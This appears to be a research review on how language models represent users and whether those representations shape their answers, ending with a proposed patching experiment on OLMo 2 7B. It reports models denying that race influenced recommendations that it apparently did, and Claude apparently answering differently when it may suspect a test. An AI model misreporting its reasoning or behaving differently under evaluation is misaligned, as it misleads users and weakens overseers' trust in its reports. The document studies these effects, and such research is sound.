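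*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that asking a model whether the user's identity affected its answer is an unreliable check for researchers who can't see inside it. The team tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with about 120,000 requests to recommend universities, or to recommend neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. A request could state the user's race, contain features of a dialect, or mention something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering with an organization that mainly serves Black communities.

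For each answer, the researchers averaged the user's racial group's share of the population across the recommended places. Stating a race raised this average the most, except for white users, whose recommendations stayed close to the default. Mentioning something associated with a group raised it less but reliably. Dialect had little effect on which places the models recommended, but it changed the reasons they gave. When users had the same transport needs, the models told Black users that a neighborhood was near subways and buses, and Asian users that it was accessible by car.

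The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. When a user had stated a race other than white, the models usually agreed that it had. When users had only hinted at their race, the models agreed at most 7.7 percent of the time. These are the average shares of Black residents in the neighborhoods recommended to Black users:

| Model | No hint of identity | Model denies that race played a part | Model agrees that it did |
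|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

Recommendations still shifted when the models denied any influence, but much less than when they admitted it, so the models' replies carried some information. For universities, the shifts for Black users were smaller, at most 2 percentage points, and GPT-4o Mini showed practically none.

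Kantharuban and colleagues describe the denials as hiding the effect of race from users, but they didn't ask the models what race they had inferred. If the mention of a volunteer organization led straight to places associated with it, a model could correctly deny using race, though the user would still be misled about why she got that list. The models did associate these cues with racial groups, since each model had supplied the associations when the researchers asked for them. That makes an inference about race plausible but doesn't show that the recommendations depended on it.

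### Users whom the model recognizes

In *user awareness in frontier models*, a more recent study published by Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used names that current models recognize. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the email address of the user's account into the model's prompt. The researchers gave Claude 280 user identities and set it tasks for which the user's identity should be irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its own behavior in moral dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems and answered borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers.

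Claude treated well-known people in AI slightly differently from ordinary users. It was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems, and the grades it gave were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individual names had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas was 5 points lower, and it was suspicious of borderline requests 7.3 points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, it was suspicious 14 points more often.

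Recognizing a user wasn't enough to change how Claude treated them. When asked what it knew about the user, Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 percent of the famous people. But in a version of the dilemmas without step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 5's confidence barely changed (0.24 points) when the user was an actor, athlete or other celebrity. Its answers did change when the user was an invented person with a job at an AI organization, in the same direction as for famous AI researchers but by less. So Claude's treatment seems to depend on the user's connection to AI rather than fame.

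These effects don't divide simply into harm and preference, because harsher grades for certain users aren't personalization anyone would want. Training that discourages models from using race or gender may not cover a person's employer or reputation.

Another possible explanation is that the names change the model's estimate of whether it is being tested. A message from an AI safety researcher is more likely than most to be a test, and a model may answer more cautiously if it represents the conversation as a possible test. Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84 percent of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5 percent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such mentions are too rare to explain the results. But a model can represent a test without mentioning it, so the low rates don't rule out this explanation.

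The pattern extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident in the dilemmas with Askell's name than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. All of these comparisons changed the prompt rather than editing the models' internal activity.

### Reports from inside production models

The companies that build closed models can read and edit them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model, $V$, turns a vector of internal activity $h$ into a short description in words. A second copy, $R$, turns the description back into a vector. Training reduces the average difference between the original vector and the reconstruction:

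$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstruction works only if the description preserves much of what was in the activity. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation. The descriptions often include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, but they also contain many false details, so the researchers put more trust in general themes and in points that recur across neighboring tokens.

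Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested, long before the reply began, that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later answer in and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. Here the model's treatment of the user closely followed its apparent inference, and both were wrong.

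To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the word "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian. They also searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. Such examples could teach a model to look for hints of a user's native language. They could also teach it to prepare a Russian reply without inferring anything about the user, and the references to Russian might reflect that preparation. The researchers didn't test the link directly by editing the inferred language inside the model to see whether the reply changed.

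They did make that kind of edit for other beliefs. In one test, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference. This made it give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. They could presumably change "native Russian speaker" in the same way. The method also found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in conversations where it never mentioned one, so the silence in Zhong and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence.

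A second Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), addresses whether models use the same representations to make statements and to decide what to do. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. It argues that the model also uses these directions to reason silently. In post-trained Claude models, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appear along these directions while the model is still reading the user's message.

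To support the study's argument, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior then improved even when nobody interrupted, and ablating the representations of those principles largely reversed the improvement. Here, the representations behind what the model would say also affected what it did, as shared use requires. But the experiment concerned the model's own principles, and an estimate of a user's income or gender may not work the same way.

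## Why can prediction and treatment come apart, and which experiment would show the reason?

If editing a model's estimate of a user's wealth changes its guess about her income but not the advice it gives her, there are several possible explanations. The model may have two separate estimates of her wealth, or one that it uses only for some requests. The estimate may have no connection to the advice, or her wealth may be irrelevant to what she asked. The edit or the measurement may also have been faulty. Most experiments on user representations can't distinguish between these explanations, but each would produce a different pattern of results across questions, token positions and stages of training.

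### Separate copies, or one copy and a switch

A model could form separate copies of an estimate because it processes a conversation at many token positions. It might estimate the user's wealth at the end of her first message and use that estimate to answer questions about her. When she asks for advice, it might form a new estimate from the same cues at the tokens of her request. If the model uses separate copies, an experiment should find a double dissociation, in which editing the first copy changes only the model's guess about her income and editing the second changes only its advice.

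Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, ran a test of this kind on a different distinction, between what someone believes and what is true. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. Models with about 7 billion parameters could answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. They then searched for a subspace, a small set of directions, that controlled the answer about Anna. When they copied the activity in this subspace from a story with a different color, the model gave that color as Anna's belief.

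This subspace had 89 to 95 percent as much control over answers about the cup's real color as over answers about Anna's belief. If the models stored beliefs and facts separately, it would have controlled only the answers about Anna. Other subspaces, at the words of the question, determined whether the model reported the color Anna believed the cup to be or the real one. Copying these from the other story did not bring in its color. The models therefore seem to store the color in a single place and use a separate switch to select which color to report. Gated use could work the same way, with one estimate of the user's wealth and a switch at the words of her request that determines whether the model uses it.

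The study also shows that finding different directions isn't enough to infer separate copies. Steele and colleagues compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model has to infer from what a character saw. Each kind had an eight-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces overlapped in only about three dimensions. In base models, each subspace still had 74 to 97 percent as much control over the other kind of belief as over its own.

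### A gate learned in post-training

If post-training teaches a model not to use its estimate of a user's wealth when giving salary advice, the base model's advice should depend more on that estimate than the post-trained model's does.

There is good evidence that post-training can change how a model's answers use what it represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts. Probes of the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers less accurate on average. In another task, the models judged whether negated statements were true, and post-training improved their answers. Probes could identify which statements were true almost perfectly in every model,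 but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this.

Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of post-training for two models, and copied internal activity between each model's checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, copying the activity at the positions after the German text transferred the change in the answers, while copying the activity at the text itself did not. A gate would probably operate at these later positions, because they contain the question. But the models only had to make judgments about texts, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training makes them use information for one kind of request and ignore it for another.

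Post-training can also increase a user's influence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training barely changed how a model retrieved answers but strengthened the attention heads that carried the user's stated opinion. The ten strongest of these heads in the post-trained model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, but selecting them by their strength after post-training exaggerates the difference. Across all the early heads, the increase was about a third.

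A comparison with the base model must include predictions as well as advice, because post-training might weaken the influence of wealth on everything a model says about a user. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that describing a demographic group to base models helped them predict the group's judgments about matters such as politeness, but on average it did not help post-trained models. However, post-training can't be the only reason models don't use such information, since Robbani found that even a base model made little use of accurate information about groups.

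### Bypass, disconnection and correct indifference

In a bypass, the cue changes the advice through its topic or style, so editing the wealth estimate makes no difference.

Researchers could test this by making the cue about someone else. "My neighbor went to boarding school" keeps the topic but is much weaker evidence of the user's own wealth. If it changes the advice as much as "I went to boarding school" does, the effect probably comes from the topic. To test for an effect of style, they could have the user paste in a message that someone else wrote.

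Another possibility is that a model represents the user's wealth but has no mechanism for using it in advice. In that case, unlike with a gate, no change to the request would make the model use the estimate. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Gemma 2 2B. A probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", but the model still often made up answers about the invented ones. Steering the model along the difference between its average activity for the two kinds of question made it refuse even less often.

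Galeone and colleagues trace this gap to pretraining. They compared a direction for detecting invented things with a direction for refusing to answer, and the cosine between the two was almost the same before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). This is weak evidence against a gate learned in post-training that controls when the model uses the information, because they calculated both directions from the weights that convert the model's final activity into word probabilities. The result shows that tuning hardly altered the relevant weights, but earlier layers could still have learned such a gate.

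Sometimes a model's estimate of the user shouldn't affect the answer. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a creative user who asks a basic factual question about music. A model could add a remark about composing, but the facts are the same for everyone. Similarly, Gemini may have given two very different users almost the same salary advice because the job had a going rate.

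Researchers can't tell from a single request whether a model correctly ignores a user attribute because it is irrelevant, or whether a gate blocks the attribute's influence or a connection to the output is missing. To distinguish these explanations, they need to vary whether the attribute is relevant separately from whether the output is a prediction or an action. For example, they could test a prediction that the user's wealth should not affect, such as her birth month, and advice that it should affect, such as a hotel budget.

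### Dissociations that are only apparent

If editing the wealth estimate doesn't change the salary advice, researchers should check whether another change could, such as giving the user ten more years of experience. If the recommended salary still barely changes, the question is too insensitive to show a dissociation between prediction and treatment.

An edit may also fail because other parts of the network compensate for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The common method of ranking heads by how much the output changes when each is ablated alone was poor at finding these backups, scoring 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the three primary heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. If a model had similar backups for its estimate of a user's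 wealth, and they affected only its advice, ablating the main estimate would change its guess of the user's income but leave its advice almost the same.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of this apparent repair occurs because the compensating heads already partly offset other components in the unedited model. Suppose one component raises the recommended salary by \$10,000, and a second responds by lowering it by \$4,000. Ablating the first also removes the second's response, so the salary falls by only \$6,000 even though no backup has taken over. Researchers can test for this by ablating the first component at several strengths. An offsetting response should shrink steadily as the ablation gets stronger, while a backup may take over only once most of the original signal has gone.

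Edits can also push a model's activity outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every number in the edit comes from a real prompt. Suppose that normal activity fills a circle of radius $r$ centered at the origin, and that two prompts produce the vectors $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, about 41 percent farther than the edge of the circle.

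Grant and colleagues note that this is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but that it can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. In an experiment on users, such a pathway could create a false link between wealth and salary advice, or hide a real one.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a good control for general disruption caused by an intervention. Patching at one token position recovered 24.3 percent of an effect on the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position recovered none. Both patches left the activity equally close to normal, so general disruption can't explain the difference. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers another option, which is to move the activity along a curve fitted to the model's normal activity instead of in a straight line.

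The choice of steering direction also matters. Sadeghi and Becker repeated their comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference in averages as the best probe was. Automatic scoring can also miss a failed edit. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), one steering setting received a compliance score of 0.276 even though 98.3 percent of its outputs were repetition loops.

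### Beliefs and actions in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured a model's beliefs, values and actions in the same task. The beliefs were about a maze, not a user, so the study shows how a gap between beliefs and actions can arise and how hard it is to measure, but not how models treat people.

The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated where the model represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also inferred how much the model valued each position from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap is the value it lost by not choosing the best move given these beliefs and values:

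$$R = \max_{a'} \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a') - \sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability that the probes assign to state $s$, $g(s,a)$ is the value of the position that move $a$ leads to from $s$, and the maximum is over all possible moves $a'$.

Suppose that the probes put the model at position A with probability 0.8 and at position B with probability 0.2, and that it can move up or right:

| Move | Value from A | Value from B | Expected value |
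|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 0 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6. If it moves up, the gap is zero.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes became less accurate after reasoning. On states they had not seen in training, the rate at which they found the exact position fell from 34.8 percent to 13.1 percent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

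But the gap can shrink just because the probes become less certain. If they gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each in the example, moving up would be worth 2.5 and moving right 3.0. The gap for moving right would fall from 1.6 to zero, even though the model's move and values hadn't changed. Restricting the analysis to decisions where all the probes were correct doesn't solve the problem, because the probes became less certain there too.

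The estimates of the model's values are also doubtful. The researchers fitted them separately before and after reasoning. On new states, the estimates predicted 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. Poor estimates make the model's moves look inconsistent, so part of the fall in inconsistency may reflect better estimates after reasoning.

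The model's answers to direct questions provide clearer evidence of a gap between what it can report and what it does. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked. In another test, its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but the accuracy of its answers about the maze changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. But the model answered these questions in separate runs, so it may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

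They also tried to change the model's moves by editing its activity during reasoning. Steering toward a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activity at up to 12 reasoning tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 percent of cases. Changing the text worked much better. Adding a sentence saying that a different move was correct made the model prefer that move in 62.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how strongly it had preferred its original move.

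These edits targeted the model's choice of move, so they don't show whether changing its belief about its position would change the move. The model also still had access to the original maze and its earlier reasoning, which may be why even replacing all the activity at those tokens usually failed.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want, have found a similar gap. A model may correctly state what another person believes and then fail to act on it.

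*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on household tasks in which each agent had different information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but the models correctly answered an average of 45.0 percent of questions about one another's knowledge.

That contrast exaggerates the gap, because the first figure requires three successes in a row and the second counts each attempt separately. When each attempt is counted separately for both, Gemini Pro completed 6.7 percent of the hard tasks and passed the belief questions 63.3 percent of the time. On the standard tasks, it did better at acting (39.2 percent) than at answering (27.5 percent). The gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

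In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well models infer beliefs and how well they use them. In one test, models read about five people with changing calendars, then had to state what each person believed about everyone's availability and choose the best meeting schedule given those beliefs. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right, but only 309 of its 455 schedules (67.9 percent) were the best available.

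In a related comparison with 335 schedules, the researchers gave Claude the correct beliefs. The number of best schedules it found rose from 232 to 259 when they described the beliefs in words, and to 283 when they used symbols. At least half of the failures remained, so many of them probably came from difficulty with scheduling. The task is also a poor test of whether a model uses people's beliefs, because a model could usually succeed while ignoring them. In 96.1 percent of a larger set of cases, the best schedule for the real calendars was also the best one given a person's beliefs.

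Yin and colleagues found that giving models correct information about a person's beliefs helped some of them act. Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 of 40 household tasks without this information and 30 with it. But Qwen3.5-4B completed only 8 of 40 with the information, even though it correctly answered all 218 separate questions about where a person would look for an object when the person's beliefs were provided.

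*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether smaller models that process images and text could guide or mislead a partner looking for a reward. Although the prompts already described the agents' beliefs and observations, most models failed to point consistently toward or away from the reward through their gaze and movement. When they did, their partners often failed to respond. Telling the models to consider their partner's beliefs made no reliable difference.

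van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations for these gaps: models lack the ability, they have it but don't use it unless prompted, or they represent the beliefs but don't connect them to their choice of action. They find some support for the second, because models do better when a prompt tells them to think about the other person first. The scheduling results suggest another explanation, which is that a model may use the right beliefs but plan badly.

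A model might likewise estimate a user's income only when someone asks about it, as Gemini may have done. To find out whether a model's representations of other players' beliefs affect its actions, van Duijn and colleagues propose editing those representations while the model plays a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, in which nobody asks it what the others believe. They know of no experiment that has done this. An experiment on users should edit the model's estimate of a user's wealth while she is asking for advice, without first asking the model about her income.

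### A proposed experiment

OLMo 2 7B would be a good model for this experiment because its developers have released the base model, the post-trained versions and the training data. Wealth would be a good attribute because many of the relevant answers are dollar amounts.

Researchers would write pairs of messages with and without a cue to wealth, such as boarding school or a ski trip to Aspen. A third version would give the cue to a neighbor. Each message would end with one of these questions:

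| Question | Type of output | Should wealth matter? |
|---|---|---|
| What do you think my family earns in a year? | Prediction | Yes |
| Which month do you think I was born in? | Prediction | No |
| How much should I spend per night on a hotel? | Action | Yes |
| How much financial aid should I ask my university for? | Action | Yes |
| What salary should I ask for in this job, given its published pay range? | Action | No |

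The financial aid question would help show whether a model has learned to ignore wealth in all sensitive financial advice (a gate) or only when wealth is irrelevant (correct indifference). Wealth is relevant to financial aid, so only a model with a gate should ignore it there.

The base model hasn't been trained to use a chat format, so comparing it directly with the post-trained chatbot would mix the effects of post-training and format. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) separated these effects with three conditions: the base model with a plain text prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat format. The questions should ask for numbers rather than be multiple choice. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three base models chose the first option for at least 94.9 percent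 of the questions, so their answers were almost no evidence of their preferences.

The researchers would then take these steps:

1. Search for a subspace that controls the income guess, as Steele and colleagues did for Anna's belief, and for another that controls the hotel budget.
2. Learn each subspace from some cues and test it on others, so that it has to represent wealth in general and not just the topic of schools or skiing.
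3. Patch each subspace from the cued run into the uncued run and measure its effect on all five questions. Do this separately at the user's message, the words of the question and the last token before the answer.
4. Copy the base model's activity at the words of the question into the post-trained model, as Laubrock did between checkpoints.

For dollar amounts, they could measure the effect of a patch as $E = \ln(Y_{\text{patched}} / Y_{\text{uncued}})$, which puts large and small amounts on the same scale. In the earlier invented example, the patch raised the income estimate from \$60,000 to \$114,000, an effect of 0.64, and the salary advice from \$80,000 to \$82,000, an effect of 0.02. To test for a gate that post-training applies to salary advice, they would calculate:

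$$G = (E_{\text{base}}^{\text{salary}} - E_{\text{post}}^{\text{salary}}) - (E_{\text{base}}^{\text{income}} - E_{\text{post}}^{\text{income}})$$

A positive $G$ means that post-training weakened the effect of wealth on salary advice more than its effect on the income guess.

The next table shows what should happen under each explanation when researchers patch the income subspace at the user's message in the post-trained model. The last column gives another result that would support that explanation.

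| Explanation | Income guess | Hotel budget | Financial aid | Salary | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared use without a gate | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | The hotel subspace also changes the income guess |
| Separate copies | Changes | Same | Same | Same | The hotel subspace changes the hotel budget but not the income guess |
| Gate learned in post-training | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | With the base model's activity at the question, salary and aid advice depend on wealth |
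| Correct indifference | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same | Salary advice depends on wealth if the user asks how long she can afford to hold out for more |
| Bypass | Changes | Same | Same | Same | The cue changes the advice even when it describes a neighbor |
| No connection | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Advice depends on the estimate only after the model has written it down |
| Inferred only when asked | Same | Same | Same | Same | A patch at the words of the income question changes the income guess |

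The birth month should stay the same. If it changes, the patch has probably disturbed the model more generally. Two other checks are to patch a random subspace of the same size and to measure how far each patch moves the activity from its normal range. The researchers should also patch several layers at once, in case there are backup copies. They should confirm that each advice question is sensitive enough by changing a fact that ought to matter, such as the user's experience or the city where she needs a hotel.

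The patch would give the same result for separate copies, bypass and a missing connection, so the experiment needs the additional tests in the last column to distinguish them. The results may also fit more than one row, because a model can combine several of these arrangements.
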